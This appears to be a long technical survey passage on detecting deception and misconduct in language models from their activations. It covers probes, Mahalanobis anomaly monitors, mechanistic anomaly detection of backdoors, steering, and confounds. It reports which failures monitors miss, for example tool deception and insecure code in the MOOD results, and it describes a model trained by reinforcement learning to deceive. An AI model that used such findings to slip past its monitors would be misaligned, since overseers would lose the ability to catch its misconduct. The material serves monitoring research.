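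The difficulty is estimating Σ. With fewer examples than numbers in the activation, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so Σ⁻¹Δμ can't be computed at all. Sadeghi and Becker deal with this by using

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets how far to shrink Σ towards a matrix that treats every direction alike. When λ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and w points along Δμ. That is the direction of the mass-mean probe, one of the seven probes that Moustafa and colleagues compared for detecting lies.

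Shrinking this far makes detection worse. Sadeghi and Becker tested their directions on true and false answers and on positive and negative reviews, using one middle layer in each of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. AUROCs were highest, at 0.96 to 0.98, when λ was close to the average variance per number, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means.

The equivalence with logistic regression is also exact only under ideal conditions. Sadeghi and Becker note that when the training classes are perfectly separable, a logistic probe with very little regularization tends towards the direction with the widest gap between them. If honest and deceptive activations have different covariances, the term that cancelled in the derivation remains, and the best boundary is curved. If activations are not Gaussian, the generative classifier may model both classes wrongly even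 when a logistic probe finds a good boundary, because the probe needs only roughly linear log odds and assumes nothing about the shape of each class.

### Modelling normal activations only

Anomaly detection drops the deceptive class. The operator collects activations from trusted text, estimates their mean and covariance, and flags any new activation whose Mahalanobis distance from the mean exceeds a threshold. Because this procedure does not model any particular concept, an alarm means only that the activation is unlike the trusted ones. The cause might be sabotage, an unfamiliar language or a new file format.

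*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. The monitor takes one activation per step, compares it with activations from successful runs and scores each run by its most unusual step. It also uses tool errors and how unusual the run's text is. The operator decides what share of good runs the monitor may flag, and the scores of trusted runs determine the threshold.

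Other methods define normal differently. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how the activation changes from each layer to the next. The method ignores correlations between the numbers in each change, so it needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each number. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to numbers that barely vary on normal text, where the most informative anomalies appear, according to the paper.

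*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) replaces the Gaussian with a second language model, trained to reproduce the monitored model's activations on ordinary text. This text contains nothing that would trigger a hidden behaviour, so the two models' activations should differ most when such a behaviour occurs. The second model works directly from the text, so the researcher doesn't have to list features.

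Mahalanobis distance can miss a concept that a probe would detect easily. Suppose an activation consists of 4,096 numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and lying raises one of them by 3. A probe that uses this number has an AUROC of 0.98. The squared Mahalanobis distance sums the squared deviations of all 4,096 numbers, so for honest statements it averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. Lying raises the average by only 9, so the AUROC is 0.53.

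#### Detecting unusual mechanisms

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look fine. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, which served as examples of normal behaviour. They then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names.

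Detection became harder on almost every dataset when the task used more names. In an earlier version, every normal prompt used the name "Alice" and every anomalous one used "Bob", so a detector could succeed by checking whether "Alice" was missing.

Mahalanobis distance on activations gave an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. On Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer and 0.790 when it gave a wrong one. The detector was therefore responding to something other than wrong answers, as mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to. A supervised probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements reached only 0.642 on Mistral, apparently because that distinction is the wrong one for detecting faulty rules.

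Results differed greatly between tasks. Averaged over all of Johnston and colleagues' detectors, the AUROC for Llama was 0.932 for addition but 0.528 for judging sentiment, although Llama had clearly learned the faulty rule for sentiment. They found that detection depended on how far apart the Alice-like and Bob-like activations were. No detector did well when the squared distance between the means of the two groups was less than 1% of the total variance. In the example of the 4,096 numbers, this share is 0.2%.

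More elaborate detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks as Mahalanobis distance. For example, comparing an activation with its nearest trusted neighbours gave results that correlated with it at 0.97. Giving the detector unlabelled activations from the test set helped more, raising the best average AUROC to 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. This approach suits an operator who wants to reduce a recurring problem, but it is less useful for catching the first instance of misconduct, because the detector needs a collection of activations that already includes some from misconduct.

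In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's parameters and record how each change affects the model's loss on a new output and on a set of trusted examples. If the same mechanism produced both, the losses should rise and fall together. The method uses losses instead of activations because an attacker can search for inputs that keep activations looking normal. It had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on language models with backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. Using it as a monitor takes a lot of compute, since every new output has to be evaluated under each altered version of the model.

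#### What leaving out the concept costs

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, compared anomaly detectors fitted to about 206,000 safe examples per model with a linear probe trained with labelled unsafe examples. The test cases were harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). On five models with 8 billion or more parameters, the Mahalanobis distance detector had an average AUROC of 0.893, while the probe's AUROC was at least 0.972 on each. At a 5% false positive rate, the Mahalanobis distance detector detected between 41% and 64% of the unsafe cases, and the probe between 91% and 96%.

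Chen and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by clustering the safe examples and comparing each new case with the nearest cluster, using a limited set of sparse autoencoder features. Their two versions averaged 0.904 and 0.909, so most of the gap remained.

However, the comparison favours the probe, because the probe had access to labelled unsafe data, but a monitor may meet misconduct that its developers did not anticipate. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such cases, called MOOD, in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. They then fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's last-token activations on safe conversations and added a weighted Mahalanobis distance to the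 guard model's score. The activations come from a model that reads the conversation, as with the falsification probe of Zhang and colleagues.

The table shows the share of each kind of failure that a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught, with and without the Mahalanobis distance. The threshold was set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Unfamiliar failure | Guard model | Guard model with Mahalanobis distance |
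|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| False claims about tools or their results | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |

For the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure, the average detection rate rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. Feng and colleagues report a higher average, rising from 38.8% to 44.8%, because they also include a familiar kind of unsafe conversation, of which the guard model caught about 91% either way. Mahalanobis distance helped with every kind of failure, but the combined monitor missed more than 90% of the cases involving deception about tools or insecure code.

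To find out why, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model, based on Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay along the same line, so their Mahalanobis distances were not unusual and added little. The researchers suggest that a model can lose distinctions that its training did not require. But fine-tuning the guard model can't be the whole explanation, because measuring the distance in the original Gemma model's activations raised the reported average only to 39.4%.

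Insecure code and deception about tools lay further from the line and had the largest relative gains, but they started near zero. The way the scores were combined may have limited those gains. Feng and colleagues used the largest weight that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, which limited how much an unusual activation could add to the total.

Leaving out the concept also causes false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them, but with Mahalanobis distance added it flagged 98.4%. Including 20 of the Swahili conversations when fitting the Gaussian reduced this to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate. The fix is easy once someone has noticed the problem and confirmed that the new text is harmless, but it has to be repeated for each new kind of harmless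 text.

Chen and colleagues had the same problem with two unfamiliar sets of harmless text. One of their detectors had AUROCs between 0.265 and 0.750 on the six models they tested, so on some models it rated harmless text as more suspicious than unsafe text. Adjusting the scores within each cluster raised the AUROCs to between 0.962 and 0.986, about the same as the supervised probe's. However, the adjustment used 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones, so the detector was also using labelled examples of what it was meant to catch.

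## What the fitted weights and scores allow you to conclude

A linear probe and a generative classifier can flag exactly the same inputs, but their fitted parameters have different meanings. A probe's weights specify how to combine the numbers in an activation so that the concept stands out. The difference between the class means shows which of those numbers change when the concept does. A researcher who uses the probe's weights to infer which numbers change can be badly wrong. Even a correct inference doesn't show whether the model uses the concept to produce its output. Testing that requires changing something inside the model and observing the effect on its output.

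### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they began to interpret the weights of classifiers trained on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. They warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

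Two numbers are enough to show the difference. Let c be +1 when a model lies and −1 when it is honest, with both equally common, and let its activation be

h₁ = c + n + e₁

h₂ = n + e₂

Here n is a disturbance with variance 4 that affects both numbers, such as the topic of the conversation. The terms e₁ and e₂ are private noise, each with variance 0.25. All the noise is Gaussian, and only h₁ contains the concept.

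The concept is hard to read from h₁ alone because n has a standard deviation of 2, as large as the gap between lies and honest statements. But h₂ measures n with little noise, so a decoder can remove most of n by subtracting h₂ from h₁. The best weights, from the formula Σ⁻¹Δμ in the previous section, are proportional to (1, −0.94). The second weight is slightly smaller in magnitude than 1 because subtracting h₂ also brings in e₂. The pattern is (1, 0) because a change in c changes h₁ but not h₂.

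Reading the weights as a map would lead someone to conclude, falsely, that h₂ is nearly as involved in lying as h₁ and that it falls when the model lies. In an example by Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. They point out that a researcher can infer from two nonzero weights only that at least one of the two channels contains the signal.

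The filter detects lies much better than the pattern does. The filter's score, h₁ − 0.94h₂, averages +1 for lies and −1 for honest statements, with a noise variance of 0.49 and an AUROC of 0.98. Used as a probe, the pattern reads h₁ alone, which has a noise variance of 4.25 and an AUROC of 0.75. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest statements, the filter catches 71% of the lies and the pattern catches 9%.

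However, the filter works only as long as the same disturbance affects both numbers. Suppose that in deployment h₂ varies as much as before but independently of h₁. Subtracting it now adds a second disturbance instead of removing the first, and the noise variance rises to 8.0. The filter's AUROC falls to 0.69, while the pattern's stays at 0.75. At the old threshold, the filter now flags 28% of honest statements instead of 1%.

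An operator who knows the pattern can repair the filter without new labels. The best filter for a pattern a is proportional to Σ_h⁻¹a, where Σ_h is the covariance of all the activations, lies and honest statements together (Haufe et al.). The operator can estimate Σ_h from unlabelled activations collected in deployment. In the example, this gives a new filter of (1, 0) and brings the AUROC back to 0.75, the best any linear probe can do once h₂ no longer helps. The repair assumes that lying still moves the activation in the same direction as before.

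### Converting a filter into a pattern

The same relation works in the other direction, so a researcher who has already trained a probe can compute its pattern:

pattern ∝ Σ_h w

In the example, Σ_h has 5.25 and 4.25 on its diagonal and 4 elsewhere. Multiplying it by the filter gives

(5.25 − 4 × 0.94, 4 − 4.25 × 0.94) ≈ (1.49, 0)

which has the direction of the true pattern. Dividing by the variance of the probe's score, also 1.49, gives (1, 0) exactly. Each entry of Σ_h w is the covariance between one number in the activation and the probe's score. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the researcher therefore needs 4,096 covariances and never has to invert a matrix.

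Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data. The converted patterns correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99. The raw weights correlated with it at 0.44 without regularization and at 0.76 with the best penalty they tried. The weights also varied more between datasets, because they depend on both the noise and the signal.

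A penalty that sets most of a probe's weights to zero makes the probe look easier to interpret, but you still can't infer from the weights which channels carry the concept. The concept can be spread over many channels even when the probe has few nonzero weights, or found in only one channel when it has many.

The conversion is linear and assumes that the part of the activations the score doesn't explain is uncorrelated with the score. It gives the pattern of the score, which is the pattern of the concept only if the probe extracts the concept well. If a lie detector has learned to recognize the word "no", the conversion gives the pattern of "no". Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a probe's held-out accuracy before interpreting its pattern. But held-out accuracy would not expose this mistake if the held-out data had the same confound. When two processes always occur together,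 as lying and "no" did in the card experiment, the pattern includes both.

For a yes-or-no concept, the difference between the class means points in the same direction as the converted pattern of a least-squares probe. A researcher with labelled data can therefore find this direction by subtracting one class mean from the other, without fitting a probe.

### Causes and effects

A pattern shows which numbers vary with a concept, but not whether the concept changes the numbers or the numbers produce the concept. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, argue that the answer depends on both the experiment and the direction of the model. In a stimulus-based experiment, the condition comes before the brain activity, as when a person hears a sound. In a response-based experiment, the condition comes afterwards, as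 when researchers use brain activity to predict which hand a person will move. Experimenters can assign stimuli at random, but not responses.

A feature of brain activity is relevant for encoding if it varies with the condition. It is relevant for decoding if the best possible decoder using all the features would do worse without it. When the stimuli are random, the features relevant for encoding are exactly those that the stimulus affects.

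A feature's relevance for decoding does not show whether the stimulus affects it. Leaving out h₂ makes the decoder much worse, although c has no effect on h₂. A feature that the stimulus does affect can also be irrelevant for decoding. If the stimulus changes one feature, which in turn changes another, a decoder that already has the first gains nothing from the second.

When the condition is a response, even an encoding model supports less. A feature that doesn't vary with the response is not a cause of it. One that does vary with it may be a cause, or some third factor may influence both. Weichwald and colleagues get further by fitting both kinds of model to the same data:

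| The feature is relevant for | If the condition is a random stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|
| encoding and decoding | It is an effect, direct or indirect | It may be a cause, or share a cause with the response |
| encoding only | It is an indirect effect, through other recorded features | It is not a direct cause |
| decoding only | It is not an effect, but helps to interpret other features | It is not a cause, but helps to interpret other features |
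| neither | It is not an effect | It is not a cause |

They applied these rules to brain-wave recordings from 18 men who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Comparing the two models gave evidence that the instruction directly affected rhythms over motor areas, visual areas or both, and that it affected several higher areas only through other parts of the brain. The encoding model alone could not have distinguished direct effects from indirect ones.

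The rules assume that causal influences never cancel exactly and that the researcher detects every dependence that exists. With limited data, a "not relevant" result often means only that the test was too weak. Converting a filter to a pattern can also miss dependences, because it detects only correlation, and variables can be uncorrelated but still dependent unless they are jointly Gaussian.

### Is a lie a stimulus or a response?

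The lies that a monitor should catch are responses, meaning that the model's activations lead to them and nobody assigns them at random. An encoding model fitted to such data can rule out some numbers in the activation as causes of lying, but it can't confirm any. A number may be higher before lies only because difficult questions raise it and also make the model more likely to lie.

Many lie-detection experiments are stimulus-based, because the researcher instructs the model to lie or to be honest. If the researcher assigns these instructions at random, an encoding model identifies their effects on the model's activations. But some of those effects may come from merely reading a word like "deceive", and may occur whether or not the model then says anything false. The experiment therefore supports a clear causal conclusion only about the instruction, although the operator wants to know about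 the lie.

Interpretation is harder for language models because every word a model writes becomes part of its own input. For experiments in which responses become new stimuli, Weichwald and colleagues suggest treating each moment as a separate variable. For a lie, this means separating the activations before the false word, which may include its causes, from those after it, which may be effects of its presence in the text. A probe that averages activations over a whole answer mixes the two.

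When Hollinsworth and colleagues write the "Yes" or "No" reply themselves, they make the lie a stimulus. This is a strong way to find out how a model represents a false reply, but it gives little evidence about what leads a model to write one unprompted.

An operator who only needs an alarm can often ignore these distinctions, because an effect of lying can reveal a lie just as a cause can. The distinctions matter if the operator wants to stop the lie before the model writes it, or to prevent it by editing the activation. An effect of the false word appears too late to give warning, and removing that effect would not remove the cause of the lie.

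### Interpreting scores instead of weights

Encoding weights can mislead in the same way as decoding weights. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that in both kinds of model, a weight reflects what a predictor contributes given all the other predictors. Suppose one value in an activation tracks how many words of prose an answer contains, and the researcher's features are the total number of words and the number of words of code. The regression will predict the value as the total minus the code, so code gets a weight of −1. Yet if the amounts of prose and code vary independently, the value is unrelated to the amount of code.

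Regularization makes the weights even harder to interpret. If two voxels carry the same information, a penalty that favours few nonzero weights may arbitrarily keep one and drop the other. Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest interpreting a model's accuracy on held-out data instead of its weights. To find out where in the brain some information is, researchers can run the same analysis on one region at a time and compare the accuracies. Similarly, for a language model, they can fit the same kind of probe at each layer.

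This is safer advice than converting every filter, but accuracy at a layer doesn't show the direction in which that layer's activations vary with the concept. A researcher needs to know that direction to change the concept.

A decoder's accuracy also supports claims only about data like the test data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a decoder that distinguishes one photograph of a cat from one of a dog. It would succeed even on signals from the retina, where any two different images produce different activity. To show that a brain region separates cats from dogs, researchers have to test the decoder on animals it has not seen. Lie detectors also need to be tested on new cases. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on one kind of lie and tested them on another, and found that accuracy can fall a long way.

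Researchers also use scores to compare whole networks. Some popular measures test whether two networks arrange the same inputs similarly, for example whether inputs with similar activations in one also have similar activations in the other. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) show that these measures can miss large differences in how the networks work. They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits. An extra training objective pushed neurons in some of these networks to specialize in single digits, while accuracy stayed at about 98.5%.

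The specialized networks resembled the ordinary ones as closely as the ordinary ones resembled each other on three standard measures. Centered kernel alignment, for example, was 0.976 in both comparisons. But a measure of how the neurons were organized by what they respond to fell from 0.958 to 0.502. This difference also made the specialized networks somewhat less accurate on heavily blurred digits, at 28% against 32%.

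The standard measures still describe how well researchers can read information out of a network, and Bertram and colleagues do not reject them. But a developer who updates a model can't use a high similarity score to show that the new version processes deception the same way as the old one.

### Readable, influential or used

Statements that a model "represents" deception can mean at least three things:

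- The concept is readable, so a probe can predict it from the activations.
- The concept accounts for variance, so the activations change substantially when it changes.
- The model uses the concept, so its output would be different if the concept had a different value inside the model.

In the two-number example, the concept is readable with an AUROC of 0.98 and accounts for about 11% of the total variance. The model's output depends heavily on the concept if the later layers compute h₁ − h₂, but not at all if they take only h₂. The activations are the same in both cases, so no decoding probe or encoding model fitted to them can show whether the model uses the concept.

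Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) produced this situation in a real network in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained a small classifier on activations from DINOv2, a vision model, to distinguish land birds from water birds. Every water bird in the training images appeared against water and every land bird against land, so the classifier could succeed by recognizing the background. To prevent this, they added a penalty whenever the classifier's output depended on the direction in which the background moves the activations.

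They measured success by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With the penalty, this accuracy exceeded 94%, far higher than with ordinary training. Because they had frozen DINOv2, its activations did not change. The original probe could therefore read the background equally well, and the background accounted for the same share of the variance, whether or not the classifier used it.

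The same experiment shows why the difference between filter and pattern matters for controlling a model. Fel and colleagues compared a range of directions, each chosen to maximize

R² × V^γ

where R² is the squared correlation between the concept and the activation's position along the direction, and V is the variance of the activations along it. When γ is 0, only prediction counts and the result is the filter. When γ is 1, it is the difference of means, and as γ grows, it approaches the direction in which activations vary most for any reason. In the two-number example, the filter has an R² of 0.67 and a variance of 0.79, while the pattern has 0.19 and 5.25. The pattern is much the worse predictor, but its product is higher, at 1 against 0.53.

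Penalizing the filter direction gave the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then declined. The difference of means was therefore a good choice but not the only good one, and the nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 percentage points better near a γ of 1.5 than with the difference of means.

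The two-number example explains the poor result for the filter. A classifier with weights of (0.94, 1) does not depend on the filter direction, because 0.94 × 1 − 1 × 0.94 is 0. But it still uses h₁, so its output changes whenever c does. Deleting the filter direction from every activation also leaves enough information to predict c with an AUROC of 0.63, whereas deleting the pattern direction leaves only h₂ and lowers the AUROC to 0.5.

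### Steering language models

Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that calling brain activity a representation implies that other regions use the information, and that researchers should ideally test this by controlling the activity. This is difficult in a brain but easy in a language model. In activation steering, a researcher adds a direction to the activations as the model runs and measures how the output changes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that testing whether a concept can be both read and used for steering is stricter than testing either alone, because a readable concept may not causally affect the output.

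Sadeghi and Becker used the family of directions described in the previous section, which runs from a filter to the difference of means, and measured how well each direction detects a concept and how well it steers. Because a strong enough push in any direction changes a model's output, they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

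The study tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten layers in each of three models. In 59 of these 60 combinations, the best probe was not the best steering direction, which was closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe at the main layer had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means. This is what the conversion formula would suggest, since the pattern of the study's ideal probe is the difference of means.

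The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. But Sadeghi and Becker took the probe texts and the steering texts from different sources. When they matched the texts, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

They also transferred directions between models with a linear map fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while transferred difference-of-means directions kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. The share kept was smaller for steering than for the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. Only three of the comparisons fitted one of the categories they had set in advance, so this is a tendency at most. If the tendency holds up, a probe that works on two models is weak evidence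 that both can be controlled in the same way.

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports an even larger gap in Llama 3.1 70B. A probe separated activations at "code" headings from those at "reasoning" headings with an AUROC of 1.000, while the difference of means scored 0.945. Steering with the difference of means cut average tool use on maths problems to 0.235, but steering with the probe direction, scaled to the same length, cut it only to 1.235. Average tool use was 1.755 when steering with a probe trained on shuffled labels.

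The difference of means doesn't always steer best. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines what Llama 3.1 8B does when its instructions conflict. At layer 12, the difference of means separated the cases better than any other direction tested, but steering with it reached only 0.156 on the paper's measure of success and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four probe directions reached 0.530. One possible explanation is that a difference of means equals the effect of the concept only if nothing else differs between the two classes, and four kinds of conflict may differ in many ways. The result is a reason to test every direction before using it for control.

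*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares many behaviours and finds that steering along the difference of means works better when that direction clearly separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it. A developer could therefore use separation to choose candidate directions, then test them by steering.

### How much an intervention proves

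If adding a direction changes the output, that shows the direction can influence the model, but not that the model uses it in normal operation, because a strong push can produce activations that no ordinary text would. One setting in *How Language Models Choose Sides* scored 0.276 on the automatic measure of success, although 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. A change in a behavioural score therefore counts as evidence only if the text is still coherent.

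Removing a direction is closer to a test of whether the model needs it. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed which language a model wrote in, across several model families. Removing it had a strong effect in some settings but did not completely erase the language from the model. The direction was enough to control the output, but the model also carried the information elsewhere. Similarly, if a model still lies after a researcher removes a deception direction, the direction may have been irrelevant, or the model may have had the same information in another form.

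Swapping is a gentler intervention because it keeps the activation's position along a direction within its usual range. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants and may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. To test whether the decision depends on gender, a researcher can replace the activation's position along the gender direction with the value from another applicant. If the screening score changes, the model uses something along that direction. The test is valid only if the swap changes nothing about the applicant except gender, which again depends on having the right direction.

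The table lists what each kind of result supports. The causal conclusions also need the assumptions behind the rules of Weichwald and colleagues.

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe has a high AUROC on held-out data | The concept, or something that varies with it, is readable in similar data | Which of the two the probe detects, and whether the model uses it |
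| One number in the activation has a large weight in a probe | The number helps this probe | Whether the number varies with the concept at all |
| One number has a large value in the pattern | The number varies with the concept, if the probe extracts the concept well | Whether a correlated property is responsible |
| A number varies with a condition that the experimenter assigned at random | The condition affects the number, directly or indirectly | Whether the output depends on the number |
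| A number varies with the model's own response, such as a lie | The number may be a cause of the response, or share a cause with it | Which of the two is true |
| Stated features explain much of the variance | The activations change in ways that these features predict | Whether the model uses the features |
| Two models have a high similarity score | They arrange the tested inputs in similar ways | Whether they work in the same way internally |
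| Adding a direction changes the output, and the text stays coherent | The direction can influence the output | Whether the model relies on it in normal operation |
| Swapping in a value from another case changes the output | The model uses information along that direction | Whether the swap changed only the concept |

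## How decoding probes go wrong

An ordinary held-out test can miss several kinds of probe failure, so each needs its own check. A probe can score well on held-out data because of a confound, such as the word "no" in the card game. A flexible probe can memorize its training material instead of learning to detect the concept, and an accurate probe can stop working when the developer updates the language model.

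### Confounds that cancel in the average

*How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) defines a confound as a variable that is not of primary interest, correlates with the decoding target and affects the recorded data. Whether a variable is a confound depends on the research question. For example, substance abuse is a confound when a researcher decodes schizophrenia from brain scans, and the roles reverse when the target is substance abuse.

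Neuroscientists often deal with confounds by balancing them across a group of people. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, showed that this protects the general linear model but not the usual way of decoding. The science blogger Neuroskeptic, in *fMRI*, illustrates the problem with two tasks, imagining apples and imagining bananas. Some people find apples harder and others find bananas harder, so the tasks are equally difficult on average. Suppose a brain region responds to effort, and its signal is one unit higher for apples in half of the people and one unit lower in the other half. The average difference is zero, so the general linear model correctly shows no effect. But researchers usually train a separate decoder for each person and then average the accuracies. If each decoder can use effort to tell the tasks apart with 80% accuracy, the average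 is also 80%, because accuracy doesn't depend on which task had the higher signal.

Todd and colleagues found this in their own fMRI data. People followed one of two rules for responding to what they saw. The rule seemed to be decodable from activity in the prefrontal cortex, where the general linear model showed no effect. The decoding result disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much each person's reaction time differed between the rules.

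Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, replied with data in which reaction time had a negligible effect on decoding the rule, however they modelled it. They accepted that decoders gain sensitivity but lose specificity, but did not think this justified returning to a less sensitive method. The two results are compatible because a confound can produce one decoder's result and have no effect on another's, so researchers have to check each dataset.

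One way to check for a confound is to try to decode it. In *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking*, a decoder was 63.14% accurate at distinguishing blocks in which people thought about themselves from blocks in which they thought about someone else. People responded more slowly in the "self" blocks, so the researchers trained the same kind of decoder to distinguish slow blocks from fast ones. Its accuracy was only 51.71%, not significantly above chance, so reaction time probably doesn't explain the original result. A developer could check a lie detector in the same way by testing whether it separates long honest answers from short honest ones.

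Confounds matter even when an operator wants only an alarm. An alarm needs only prediction, and in a passage that Neuroskeptic quotes, Todd and colleagues accept claims that a brain region's activity predicts behaviour, limiting their concern to claims that the region represents something. Snoek and colleagues point out that confounds can even help prediction, provided that they also vary with the target in the wider population. That condition can easily fail in deployment. If lies in the training data are longer than honest answers, a probe that detects length will miss a short lie, much as the filter in the two-number example failed once the disturbance changed.

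Averaging can hide a confound in language models too. Suppose lies about medicine are longer than honest answers, while lies about sport are shorter. Length is balanced over the whole dataset, but a researcher who trains one probe per topic and averages the AUROCs could get a high score from length alone. A single linear probe on the combined data would fail if it used only length, so it is a useful comparison.

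### Removing a confound without adding a bias

It is best to remove a confound before collecting the data, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did when they balanced the length of their conversations. Brain researchers often can't do this, because they learn a person's reaction times or brain size only from the experiment. Snoek and colleagues tested two corrections that researchers can apply after collecting the data. Using brain scans of 122 women and 95 men, they tried to predict whether each person was a man or a woman without relying on men's larger average brain size.

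The first correction discards people until brain size no longer correlates significantly with sex. This made the decoder seem more accurate than it was, because the discarded people tended to be the ones who were hard to classify. A developer who discards conversations to balance their length could run into the same problem. To detect it, Snoek and colleagues also tested the decoder on the discarded people and compared its accuracy on them with its accuracy on the people they kept.

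The second correction, confound regression, keeps everyone and subtracts the part of the data that the confound predicts. For an activation h and a confound c, such as length, it gives

corrected h = h − a − βc

where a regression of the activations on the confound supplies a and β. Snoek and colleagues found that fitting this regression to the whole dataset made the decoder look too bad, sometimes significantly worse than chance. The correction can push each feature's correlation with the label closer to zero than it would be by chance. If the correlation over all the data is almost exactly zero, any accidental positive correlation in the training part has to be offset by a negative one in the test part. The decoder learns the first and gets the second backwards.

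The remedy is to estimate a and β from the training set alone, then use those values to correct both the training and test sets. When Snoek and colleagues did this separately for each train-test split, the bias disappeared. They concluded that, of the methods they tested, only this one controlled for confounds properly.

Even then, confound regression can be unsafe with nonlinear classifiers. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) predicted whether a bank's customers would take up a deposit account. As an extreme test, they used the answer as the confound. Regressing it out should have removed everything useful for the prediction, but the AUROC of a small decision tree rose from 0.75 to 0.98.

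The correction can leak the answer when a feature takes only a few values. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and the correction subtracts 0.03 from it for customers who took up the account and 0.05 for those who did not. A corrected value of 0.97 or 0.95 then reveals whether the customer took up the account. Features with skewed distributions can also leak information. The correction lowered the performance of logistic regression, as it should, but improved random forests and small neural networks on seven of ten datasets each.

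Hamdan and colleagues detected the leak by shuffling each feature before the correction, which destroys any real relationship with the answer. The decision tree then had an AUROC of 0.48 without the correction and 0.99 with it. Developers who correct activations for length and then train a neural-network probe should run this test, although it missed a leak in one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues.

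### Two labels that never disagree

A score below chance can also come from the choice of training examples. In the main experiment of *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a language model plays a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to a user who claims to be an ally and give the opposite answer to one who claims to be a rival. Each prompt also sets a new code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so a probe can't find the bit by predicting a particular letter.

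| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B until it deceived every rival, then trained a linear probe to predict the secret bit from the activation just before the answer, using only conversations with allies. A developer who has never caught a model lying would have only this kind of data. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC at the final layer averaged 0.006 over three training runs.

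It would be natural to conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The table shows why the score supports neither conclusion:

1. With allies, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always equal. Training a probe to predict one is therefore exactly the same computation as training it to predict the other, and the data can't determine which of them the probe will follow elsewhere.
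2. With rivals, the two are always opposite. Whenever the probe ranks two conversations correctly by the prescribed answer, it ranks them wrongly by the secret bit. Its two AUROCs must add up to 1, so a score of 0.006 for the secret bit is a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.
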